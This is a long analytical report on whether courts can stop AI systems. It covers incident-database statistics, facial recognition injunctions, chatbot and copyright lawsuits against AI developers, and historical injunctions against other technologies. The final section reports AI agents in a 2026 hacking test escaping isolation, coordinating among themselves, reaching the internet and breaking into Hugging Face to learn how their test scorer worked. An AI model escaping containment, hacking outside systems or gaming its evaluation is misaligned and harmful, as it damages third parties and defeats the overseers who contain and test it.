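Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms that a nonprofit has kept since 2020, to test his argument about who has the authority to stop AI. He took its contents as of May 2026 and set aside 80 incidents he had used to develop his questions. He coded the other 1,400 for whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible.

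Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answered these questions independently after reading the same summary and up to eight reports on each incident. Where their answers differed, Perez decided some cases himself, including those involving physical harm or systems acting with little supervision, and settled others with six fixed rules. He resolved the rest against his own argument that stops are rare, so if only one model found a stop, he counted it. He registered the procedure before applying it to the full set, but he had already looked at the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents.

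He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, companies withdrew their own systems 76 times, government agencies stopped the system 58 times, courts 41 times, and platforms or cloud providers 34 times. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it only 32 times. Courts were responsible for about one stop in six, or 3.4% of the 1,213 incidents. Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public-law grounds, such as constitutional or human rights law, and 13 on private claims such as tort or contract.

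Some of the 41 did less than pause a system. An Australian court set aside a debt that the government's "robodebt" system had raised, after officials had already stopped using the method. An Italian court made the delivery company Deliveroo change how it ranked its riders. Perez's count also includes the order against face processing on São Paulo's state-run metro. Pi and colleagues record that a court overturned that order about seven months later, in October 2022, citing the public security exemption in Brazil's data protection law. The order counts the same in Perez's total as one that lasts for decades.

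The number is also lower because Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. He recorded none, for example, when a Silicon Valley shopping mall took its security robots out of service days after one had hit a small child. Half the incidents date from 2024 or later, which lowers the number further because lawsuits are slow. The ruling in Bridges's favour came more than two and a half years after his first scan. But even if the true figure were two or three times as high, courts would have stopped the system in at most about a tenth of the incidents.

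### What was missing when nothing stopped the system

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something it needed was missing. Perez classed 126 of these gaps (20%) as technical and 506 (80%) as legal, meaning the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or compel their use.

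One of his examples of a legal gap is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but the judges who heard the challenges allowed its use to continue. A technical gap contributed to a death in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras could not tell from the bright sky. A court order would not have helped the driver, because the car could not detect the danger.

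The legal share was 92% for economic harms and 20% for physical ones. It was 87% for tools that only produce an output and 14% for systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Facial recognition cameras resemble the output-only tools, since an operator can switch them off at once and the dispute is about who can make the operator do it.

The overall 80% legal share depends heavily on one coding decision. Perez instructed both models to count deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, because victims mainly lack a right to have it taken down, though one could equally say they lack a reliable filter. When Perez reversed the 78 cases in which this rule had settled a disagreement between the models, the legal share fell to as little as 68%. But the models had also followed the rule in many cases where they agreed. Both cited it in 249 of the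 506 legal gaps, and reclassifying all of those as technical would cut the legal share to 41%. The finding that physical harms mostly lack a technical fix depends less on this decision.

The coding was also only moderately reliable. The models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, those rates correspond to 0.46 and 0.32, though the scale tends to give low scores when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were hard, and changed the coding of five. The split between legal and technical gaps has no agreement figure.

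The database contains only what people reported. It is less likely to include a system that its operator switched off before anyone got hurt, so the 80% figure applies to publicised failures, not AI systems in general.

### Which disputes reach a judge

Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, collected 559 US federal opinions from 2006 to April 2026 in which AI played a part. In 217, the issue was the use of AI in the litigation itself, such as a filing written by a chatbot. The other 342 include 25 about biometric identification, 23 of which concerned privacy. Government bodies were defendants in only 24 of the 342, so these opinions contain little about police cameras.

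They then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database. Failures and safety problems in AI systems made up 26% of the incidents but had no clear counterpart among the opinions. Unfair discrimination and unequal performance made up 15% of the incidents, while discrimination and fairness disputes made up about 5% of the opinions. Intellectual property accounted for 135 opinions, but the nearest incident category had only two incidents.

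They argue that courts hear the harms that existing law recognises. Claimants must show an injury, sue in a court with power over the defendant, and get past any contract term that sends the dispute to private arbitration. Many therefore challenge how a company collected its data, where statutes are clearer and sometimes set fixed damages, even if their real complaint is about what the system did to them. The Illinois face template cases fit this description well.

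The study probably misses a good deal of facial recognition litigation. Yu and Hutson kept only opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence in the first ten pages, which excludes opinions that refer only to "facial recognition" or "an algorithm". The study also excludes the ACLU's case against Clearview because it was in state court. Yu and Hutson sorted the opinions by subject, technology and party, not by what the judge ordered, so the study can't be used to calculate a success rate.

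### What happens after a win

Pi and colleagues provide more information about what happens after a victory. They chose their 43 disputes for variety and good documentation, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed new patterns. Seven concern facial recognition. An operator withdrew a system in only one of the seven, when Clearview left Canada in 2020 during an investigation, before any regulator had ordered it to stop. Two led to policy changes, and the other four were unresolved or had produced little.

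In one of the policy changes, San Francisco's elected officials, not a judge, banned the city's use of facial recognition in 2019. That ban has also weakened. A 2024 lawsuit alleged that police had evaded it. In March 2024, voters allowed police to adopt surveillance tools first and seek approval within a year.

Pi and colleagues' clearest example of a slow victory comes from outside facial recognition. In 2012, people with disabilities in Idaho sued over a secret formula that set their care budgets. The state agreed in 2017 to replace it. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt for its delays and appointed an official to supervise it, but the replacement was still unfinished in 2026. Pi and colleagues conclude that clear evidence of harm matters most early in a dispute, and enforcement power matters most after a win. With 43 hand-picked cases, they can illustrate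 this pattern but can't measure how often it holds.

The fast successes in the set included Stanford's vaccine allocation algorithm and the British government's exam grading algorithm, which their operators dropped within days of the outcry. In both cases the harm was obvious and people could do the job instead. Police can also look for suspects without facial recognition, but the harm of a scan is much less visible than that of a wrong exam grade.

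### How the facial recognition orders ended

The main orders against facial recognition and similar systems include some that the defendant agreed to and some that came from regulators.

| System | Kind of order | Start | Duration or present state | How it ended or was narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising screens, São Paulo metro Line 4 | Interim, then permanent injunction | 2018 | No reported end | Still off, unless passengers consent |
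| School gates, Marseille and Nice | Decision annulled | February 2020 | Permanent | Still off; the gates never opened |
| Fugitive search, Buenos Aires | Interim injunction, then a final pause | April 2022 | More than four years | Still off; a restart depends on an audit |
| Clearview sales to most US private customers | Permanent injunction, agreed | May 2022 | No end date | Still off; exempt businesses such as banks can buy |
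| Rite Aid stores | Five-year ban and deletion order, agreed | February 2024 | Until February 2029 | Still off; the chain closed in 2025 |
| Everalbum's models | Deletion order, agreed, no judge | May 2021 | Permanent | Deletion due within 90 days, on the company's sworn word |
| South Wales Police cameras | Declaration | August 2020 | Off for less than three years | Resumed under new rules |
| São Paulo state metro | Interim injunction against processing faces | March 2022 | About seven months | Lifted on appeal |
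| Smart Sampa cameras, São Paulo | Interim suspension of the purchase | May 2023 | Days | Lifted on appeal |
| Bunnings stores, Australia | Regulator's ruling | November 2024 | 15 months | Mostly reversed by a tribunal |
| Facebook face tagging | Use condition, agreed | February 2021 | Overtaken within the year | Company closed the system, then began narrower uses |
| Clearview sales in Illinois | Injunction, agreed | May 2022 | Until May 2027 | Expires |
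| Detroit police searches | Use conditions, agreed | June 2024 | Enforceable until June 2028 | Expires |
| Clearview database, EU | Regulators' orders and fines | From December 2021 | No fine paid by April 2025 | Ignored |
| Moscow cameras | Damages from the European court | July 2023 | Cameras running | Ignored |
| Clearview database, Britain | Regulator's order and fine | May 2022 | On hold during appeal | Undecided |
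| Clearview database, three Canadian provinces | Regulators' orders | December 2021 | Courts upheld two | Compliance unclear |

Several operators of the systems that are still off had little reason to switch them back on. Rite Aid, Everalbum and Clearview had all given up the business in question before their orders took effect, so these cases provide little evidence about whether a court can stop an operator that wants to continue.

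Buenos Aires did want to continue. In October 2026 Abel reported that the courts had lifted the suspension on condition that auditors can examine the system. His is the only report of the change, which may be smaller than it sounds, since the earlier rulings already allowed a restart once the safeguards were in place. The parties are still choosing an audit method. The simplest would compare the software's inputs and outputs, and the most thorough would test each module separately. The city reportedly wants to replace its supplier with Clearview and have judges decide whose faces to load, instead of copying the whole national list automatically. The ruling also bars the supplier from training its own AI on footage from the city's cameras.

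This is the longest pause of a police system in the table, but the court was only partly responsible, because inaction by the legislature and the ombudsman also prolonged it. Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires' controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* reports that in February 2024 the court kept the system off because nobody had agreed how to audit it. The court told the city and the campaign groups to work out an institutional framework and a budget. JURIST's *Amnesty International decries Argentina's expanding AI surveillance as tool of social control* adds that the legislature has still not set up its oversight committee and that the ombudsman never filed the required reports.

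Only South Wales clearly fits the category "resumed under new rules", but Pi and colleagues describe the same sequence in the German state of Hesse, where police analyse their data with Palantir software. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the legal basis for this analysis in February 2023, the state amended its law before the end of the year, and campaigners filed a new complaint in 2024.

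The orders that expire all came from settlements. A defendant that agrees to an order rarely has reason to appeal it, so these orders are stable. But the defendant can negotiate an end date, as Detroit and Clearview both did.

Clearview and Russia could ignore orders because the authorities that issued them had no practical way to enforce them. Pi and colleagues compare Clearview in Europe with a copyright case that writers brought against Anthropic. Both cases involved well-documented harm and organised support for the people affected, but the writers won a settlement because a US court had power over Anthropic.

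### Why some orders held

In five of the 17 rows, a judge ordered an unwilling operator not to run a system. Three of those orders stood (the Line 4 screens, the French school gates and Buenos Aires), and appeal courts lifted the other two (the state metro and Smart Sampa). Only the Line 4 screens were in use when the judge ruled, and they served advertisers, so none of the five orders shut down a running police system.

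Public safety explains the difference better than timing does. The two orders that didn't last also concerned systems not yet in use, but those systems were for security, and neither the advertising screens nor the school gates had a comparable claim to protect the public from crime. The exception is Buenos Aires, where the system searched for fugitives and the suspension survived.

Buenos Aires and Marseille differed from Smart Sampa in whether the operator had broken a rule that clearly applied to it, and this explanation fits all five cases. ViaQuatro, the company that ran Line 4, had not asked passengers for consent. In the state metro case, the court that overturned the order held that the public security exemption applied.

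That account is plausible, and it agrees with Pi and colleagues' advice to frame challenges around procedural rights. But anyone looking for an explanation of five known results will probably find one that fits. Even if the five cases were a random sample, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. They are not random, because they all attracted lawyers, campaigners and journalists. Two of the three successes also involved an operator with a weak case for keeping its system, so the broken rule may have mattered less than it seems.

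The table also leaves out suits that produced no order, which matter to anyone deciding whether to sue. These include the challenge to London's policy, Popova's and Kuznetsova's cases in Moscow, and Woodruff's in Detroit. Clearview accounts for five of the 17 rows, so one company's habits can look like a general pattern.

The dates of suspensions are also uncertain. Chatham House dates the Buenos Aires suspension to April 2022, AI Justice Atlas' *Argentina* attributes it to an appeal ruling in 2023, and JURIST refers to a challenge in 2024. All three describe the same pause, which successive rulings renewed, but it could be counted as three. Chatham House also describes the system as in regular use until 2022, although the last search in the system's logs was in December 2020. A better test of how often courts stop AI systems, and for how long, would take every suit filed in one country,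 including those that failed, and check whether the system was running two years after each ruling.

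## Lawsuits against chatbots and general-purpose AI models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents, can do many tasks, so stopping one affects far more people than switching off a police camera. In the United States, claimants have asked judges to freeze OpenAI's restructuring, order its models destroyed, require chatbots to be safer for children and keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii. By early December 2026, no judge in these cases had stopped a model. Judges have issued two quick orders, one locking a single ChatGPT account and one protecting the developer Anthropic from the US government.

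### Musk's attempt to freeze OpenAI's restructuring

Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI as a nonprofit. In August 2024 he sued it in federal court, alleging that its leaders had used his donations to build a business. With his own AI company, xAI, and a former OpenAI board member, Shivon Zilis, he asked for an interim injunction to stop the defendants from:

- making agreements with investors not to fund OpenAI's competitors;
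- sharing directors or sensitive information between OpenAI and Microsoft;
- converting OpenAI to a for-profit business or transferring its important assets;
- having OpenAI do business with companies in which a defendant had a material financial interest.

None of the four requested orders would have taken a model out of use. On 4 March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused them all in an *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* written by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers.

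The request about investors failed for lack of evidence. xAI relied on newspaper articles, which are hearsay, and had no supporting statement from any investor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the allegation in a sworn declaration. xAI had also raised more than $11 billion, which made irreparable harm hard to show.

Two other requests failed on standing. The first concerned people with links to both OpenAI and Microsoft, who had left their OpenAI roles months before Musk's side complained. As in *Lyons*, a past wrong was not enough to obtain an order about future conduct. The second was over self-dealing, and California law lets only certain people, such as current directors and members, sue a nonprofit on that ground. Musk and Zilis no longer qualified.

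The request to block the conversion came closest to succeeding. Musk had given OpenAI more than $44 million. If he gave it on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit, the gift may have created a charitable trust, which OpenAI's leaders could not lawfully use for private profit. But he had only emails to prove that condition, not a contract. In a 2017 exchange, he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI produced evidence that Musk had considered turning it into a for-profit himself. Gonzalez Rogers called the question a "toss-up".

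Gonzalez Rogers accepted most of the rest of Musk's argument. If the trust existed, she found, an injunction would serve the public, the balance of hardship would favour him, and using tax-deductible donations to build a private company would cause irreparable harm. Courts in the western states still use the sliding scale that *Winter* left open, under which "serious questions" about the merits can be enough if the other factors are strong. A toss-up on the merits seems to raise a serious question, so another judge might have granted the injunction. But Gonzalez Rogers reasoned that the other factors all depended on whether there was a trust.

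She instead offered an early trial on that claim in autumn 2025, because she thought the whole case would not be ready until 2027 or 2028. The trial took place in spring 2026. On 18 May, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer plans to appeal and stresses that nobody ruled on the charitable trust, according to the Daily Journal. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact, Fortune (2026) reports.

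OpenAI restructured while the case was pending, and by the time of the trial its nonprofit arm owned about a quarter of the for-profit company. An interim injunction would have blocked the restructuring for more than a year at the request of a claimant who turned out to have sued too late. Judges hesitate to act before trial because they worry about outcomes like this. But refusing the injunction let OpenAI complete the restructuring, which a court will now find much harder to undo if it was unlawful.

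### Copyright claims and the models trained on the works

Copyright holders have an advantage over most people who want to stop an AI model, because copyright law lets them ask a court to destroy infringing copies. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked the court to destroy all GPT models and training sets that contained its work, which would have taken the models behind ChatGPT out of use.

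By mid-May 2026, the court's record of the case had more than 1,300 entries, according to *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026). Lawyers had fought over training data and the records of millions of users' conversations, and the trial court was still far from a decision. Meanwhile, OpenAI released new models and ChatGPT became part of many people's work. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, thinks this makes it very difficult for a judge to rule that training on freely available material is unlawful.

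Other news publishers did not get that far. Raw Story and another publisher sued OpenAI for damages and an injunction, because it had removed copyright notices from articles before using them to train ChatGPT. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024), they argued that earlier versions of ChatGPT had produced a significant amount of plagiarised text, so the current version would probably reproduce their work without the notices. The judge dismissed the suit for lack of standing. Publishers struggle to show that a chatbot will probably copy a particular article, much as a passer-by can't show that a facial recognition camera will probably misidentify her.

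By one count that Wilf-Townsend cites, copyright holders have filed 105 suits against AI companies. Only one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, had led to major liability by May 2026. Writers sued because Anthropic had used their books, including pirated copies, to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was lawful but that downloading and keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models.

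The FTC's order against Everalbum also covered the models, because the FTC objected to the company's use of the photos to develop its software. Alsup found fault only with how Anthropic had obtained and stored the books. Unless a court decides that training itself infringes copyright, a claimant has little basis for an order against the finished model.

### Deaths, delusions and a locked account

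A third group of suits concerns harm to users, mostly from conversations about suicide, violence or delusions. The claimants' injuries are undisputed, so standing is not an obstacle. They often argue that the chatbot is a defective product, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless.

In one of the first of these lawsuits, a Florida family sued Google and the maker of Character.AI after their 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily, died by suicide. Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. Both companies settled in January 2026, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*. A father has since sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to kill himself. Google says Gemini referred the son to a crisis hotline several times.

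The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They want damages and an order that would make OpenAI check the age of every ChatGPT user, give parents controls over children's accounts, end any conversation that turns to suicide or self-harm, and submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor. The order would set conditions on ChatGPT's use but leave it online. In February 2026, California's courts combined about a dozen related suits into one proceeding, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

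A woman who sued under the name Jane Doe got an order much faster. She alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. He had recently left a mental health facility, and she feared he would use ChatGPT to plan something worse. In the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), her lawyers asked the court to bar OpenAI from giving him access to any of its products and to require it to check that he had not opened new accounts.

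Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on 13 April 2026, days after Doe sued, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until 6 May, when the judge would consider a longer order. Doe could identify one dangerous person and one likely victim, and OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order placed almost no burden on the company. The same reasoning would not support an order against the model, which hundreds of millions of people use.

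### What the states want

State attorneys general can sue without having been harmed themselves, much as the FTC did not have to find a wrongly accused customer before acting against Rite Aid. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker on 8 January 2026, in the first state suit over harm from a chatbot.

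Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General alleges that they put speed to market ahead of safety and ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. The suit has ten counts, including negligence, product liability and public nuisance. According to PPC Land (2026), the state wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, the surrender of profits and an injunction. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that, among other changes, Florida is seeking an order that bans collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

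The penalties could matter more than the ban on collecting data. The total depends on what a court counts as one violation, as under the Illinois Act. If the court counted one violation per user and found that OpenAI had misled a million Floridians, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion.

Several other states sent OpenAI a subpoena in June, while it was preparing to go public, according to Fortune (2026). On 14 October eight attorneys general sued the company. Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that they accuse it of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI answers that its age-based protections lead the industry and that it wants to work with states on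 rules for every company.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, told Axios that such cases could lead to rules requiring companies to test models for specific harms before releasing them. He conceded that these tests would be narrower than the general safety testing some campaigners want. Such a rule could delay a release, but none of the chatbot suits had produced one by early December 2026.

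### Changes before any judgment

Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products before any verdict. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and it did so the following month. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after the Raine family sued. Both changes resemble orders that claimants were seeking, and the Raines had asked for parental controls.

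The suits were probably one cause among several. The Florida family had sued Character.AI a year before it restricted teenagers, and a judge had refused to dismiss the case that May. But the company attributed the change to news reports and questions from regulators, and two US senators had proposed a ban on AI companions for minors the day before its announcement. Kentucky's suit and the settlement with the family came too late to explain the limits. OpenAI's timing points more clearly to a lawsuit, although the Raines' story was also front-page news. The effect of a suit is hard to separate from the effect of its publicity, as it was with Facebook's face tagging.

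Attorneys general may now have more influence than private claimants, because they can investigate a company before they sue. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some chatbot companies have begun to change their policies to prepare for possible investigations.

Voluntary changes have not ended the litigation. Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker less than two months after the limits on minors took effect. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's web page on parental controls and replies, "Not so." A company can also loosen a limit that no court has ordered. If a settlement put Character.AI's age limit into a court order, claimants could enforce it. The ACLU's settlement did this with Clearview's promise to drop private customers, turning it into an injunction.

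### Suits to halt a model until it is safe

In May 2025, Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and academic who lives in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in federal court to keep its products out of the state until the company could show that it had adequate safety measures. People worried about catastrophic risks from AI would want this kind of order. Hunt, who represented himself, had spent two years trying to persuade state legislators to regulate AI.

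In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt explains that he wanted a pause, not a permanent ban. He based his conditions largely on OpenAI's own promises. For example, the company would have to restore its commitment to spend 20% of its resources on safety research and follow its published plan for handling AI as intelligent as humans. That was shrewd, because a company can hardly call its own promises unreasonable. But a broken public promise does not give every citizen a right to sue.

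In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, the plaintiff also asked for an emergency order when he filed the suit. Two weeks later he replaced his complaint with a new version, which cancelled the request, and he did not make another request. The court therefore had no emergency request to decide when Judge Jill Otake dismissed the case for lack of standing on 17 September 2025.

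Hunt had warned of lost jobs, misinformation, damage to Hawaiian culture and threats to infrastructure. Otake noted that he had often written that these harms "could" or "may" happen, but federal law requires a threatened injury to be "certainly impending". She also found that he had not shown they would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii. He argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a stake, but she replied that expertise is not an injury.

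She also doubted that the order would help, because if OpenAI left Hawaii, other companies with comparable systems could stay. This objection rarely arises over police cameras, because the force that runs them is usually the only one scanning that street. In response, Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's failure to limit greenhouse gases, even though other sources of emissions would remain. Otake said that case was different because Congress had given people a right to bring such challenges. Her answer suggests that legislators could address the problem by creating a similar right for AI safety, though a claimant in federal court would still need a concrete interest to protect.

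Hunt might have done better in a state court. He argued that Hawaii's courts accept expertise and long involvement in an issue as grounds to sue, and Otake answered only that federal courts are stricter. OpenAI could probably have moved a state case to federal court, but a federal judge who found that Hunt lacked standing would normally have had to return it to state court.

Otake let him try again, and he filed a new complaint and another request for an injunction. *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that she ordered OpenAI to respond on 9 October 2025. According to *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025), the company repeated that possible future harms are not an injury and that an order against it alone would not prevent them. It is unclear how this second attempt ended. OpenAI had also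 argued that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. Otake did not rule on that argument, so it remains available as a defence against future claimants.

Other judges have been equally unreceptive. In *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed a complaint about AI's risks to humanity. He accepted that the technology might cause grave concern but told the claimants that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". In March 2026 a man in Vermont asked for the reverse, an emergency order to stop OpenAI from altering its model. The judge refused a day later (Vermont Superior Court, *Entry Regarding Motion*, 2026). Such an order would also have prevented OpenAI from fixing safety problems.

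Yu and Hutson sorted federal court opinions about AI and found none that fit their initial category for disputes over safety and certification. Hunt's suit arguably belongs there, but he had to present it as a claim about nuisance and defective products. People who have been hurt by a chatbot, or who can identify the person threatening them, have standing, but the natural remedy is money, a locked account or a safer product. People who want to stop a model before it harms anyone have no injury that a federal court will recognise.

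### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic sued the US government after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The company had wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its speech, and it won a preliminary injunction, which AI Law Wiki dates to 26 March 2026.

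The harm was already happening, it affected Anthropic in particular, and an order against one government department would end it. American courts also generally treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable harm, so a claimant who is likely to win a free speech claim meets two parts of the *Winter* test. A claimant who spoke out about a model's dangers would have this advantage only if the government tried to silence them.

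In August 2026, a federal court in California found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Like the Supreme Court in the sonar case, it sided with the government on a question of military need. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

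Other developers have sued governments with less success. In March 2026, a judge refused to suspend a California law that requires companies to publish information about their training data. Musk's xAI had challenged the law on free speech and other grounds.

AI companies' customers can also go to court. When the Commerce Department's order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Legion LegalTech, a California legal software company, sued the government. Legion had built its product on Anthropic's models, and the order covered some of its developers, who were Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked a judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion argued that AI was advancing too fast for the company ever to recover the ground it lost during a suspension.

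Anthropic restored access within eight days of Legion's suit, which left little reason for an emergency ruling. But thousands of businesses could make Legion's argument if a judge considered halting a widely used model. Legion could point to staff who had already lost the tool they worked with, while Hunt could only predict harm to Hawaii.

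## Whether an injunction could stop a more dangerous AI system

The facial recognition cases are only a partial guide to how courts would handle a more dangerous AI system. A police camera has one operator, who can switch it off at once, and each scan does a small harm. An AI agent that can break into computer networks may run in many places and do great damage before anyone notices. Two patterns probably still apply. Judges were most willing to stop a system when its operator had skipped a step the law required, and none of their orders shut down a police system that was in use. American courts have treated other feared technologies in much the same way.

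### Bacteria, alfalfa, a collider and oil rigs

In 1982 two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, for permission to spray genetically altered bacteria on crops to protect them from frost. Nobody had yet released such organisms outdoors. The university needed NIH approval because it took NIH money for genetic research. An NIH committee voted 19 to 0 for a reduced version of the plan, and the agency approved it in June 1983. Environmental groups sued. On 18 May 1984, a week before the spraying was due to start, a judge stopped it and barred NIH from approving any other outdoor release.

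In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld the order against the university's experiment but lifted the wider ban. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions in advance. NIH had warned in 1976 that altered organisms might spread and that ending the experiments would not stop them. Yet when it reviewed this experiment, it addressed that danger in one sentence, which a committee member had taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. The judges treated the lack of a proper assessment as an irreparable injury in itself. The Act applies only to federal agencies, but the court could also stop the university because the university could not lawfully proceed without valid federal approval. The court lifted the wider ban because the claimants had not shown that the law required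 a study of the whole programme.

That limit soon mattered. In June 1985 a court refused to block NIH from reviewing private firms' releases, according to the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter. The next year, according to ELR's case summary *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), a judge upheld a permit for testing altered bacteria because the Environmental Protection Agency had followed its procedures. The Berkeley scientists sprayed their potatoes in 1987, after a delay of about three years that was partly due to local opposition and further federal reviews.

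The Supreme Court made injunctions harder to get in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). The US agriculture department had not completed a full environmental study before it let farmers plant alfalfa engineered to survive a weedkiller. Growers of conventional alfalfa feared that pollen would reach their fields. A trial judge cancelled the department's decision, banned almost all further planting nationwide and barred the department from allowing even limited planting until it finished the study. The Supreme Court reversed both bans. It held that claimants must pass the ordinary four-part test for an injunction even when a required study is missing, and that the department might have found a way to allow some planting safely.

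But nobody had asked the justices to restore the cancelled decision, so the crop remained restricted until the department allowed it again in 2011. Cancelling the permission had much the same effect as the injunction that the Court struck down. A judge can't do the same to an AI model in the United States, because its developer needs no permission to run it. Perez points out that a June 2026 executive order on advanced AI states that it does not authorise mandatory clearance before release.

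In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, which they thought might create black holes that would destroy the Earth. They argued in *Sancho v. Department of Energy* that the US government had helped pay for the collider without writing an environmental study. The judge dismissed the case that September, after physicists had sent the first beam round the ring. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and did not control the collider, so there was no major federal action to study. In 2010 an appeals court added that a speculative fear of future harm does not give anyone standing to sue. Neither court had to decide whether the collider was safe. Alleging that the Earth could be destroyed did not help the claimants, because they had no evidence that this was likely and the court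 had little power over the people running the collider.

In the fourth case, a company went to court to end a government moratorium. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, a judge blocked the moratorium because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. According to Perez, the department withdrew the moratorium and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him because his injunction had covered only the first moratorium. By the time the courts had finished, rigs had left the Gulf of Mexico and new drilling permits had fallen sharply.

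### A motion to halt a model

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another set up their own message board and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then checked more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations.

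Suppose an agent in such a test enters the network of a freight company, reads its customer records for two days and leaves. The clean-up costs $400,000. The developer apologises, says it has repaired the fault that connected the test to the internet, and goes on selling the model. The freight company asks a US federal court for a preliminary injunction that would take the model offline everywhere until independent testers certify that it stays inside its test environments.

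The company clearly has standing to sue for its $400,000. To get an injunction, it must show a real threat of a second break-in, as Lyons had to show that the police would probably choke him again. Katz (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* that the state alleges OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times. Even if 80 escapes a year each hit a different American business, the annual risk to any one of roughly six million employers would be about one in 75,000.

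Some businesses run a much higher risk than others because agents do not pick their targets at random. Independent investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored their test worked. A company that stores test materials or AI code therefore has a better argument for an injunction than a freight company. Hugging Face probably has the best argument, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

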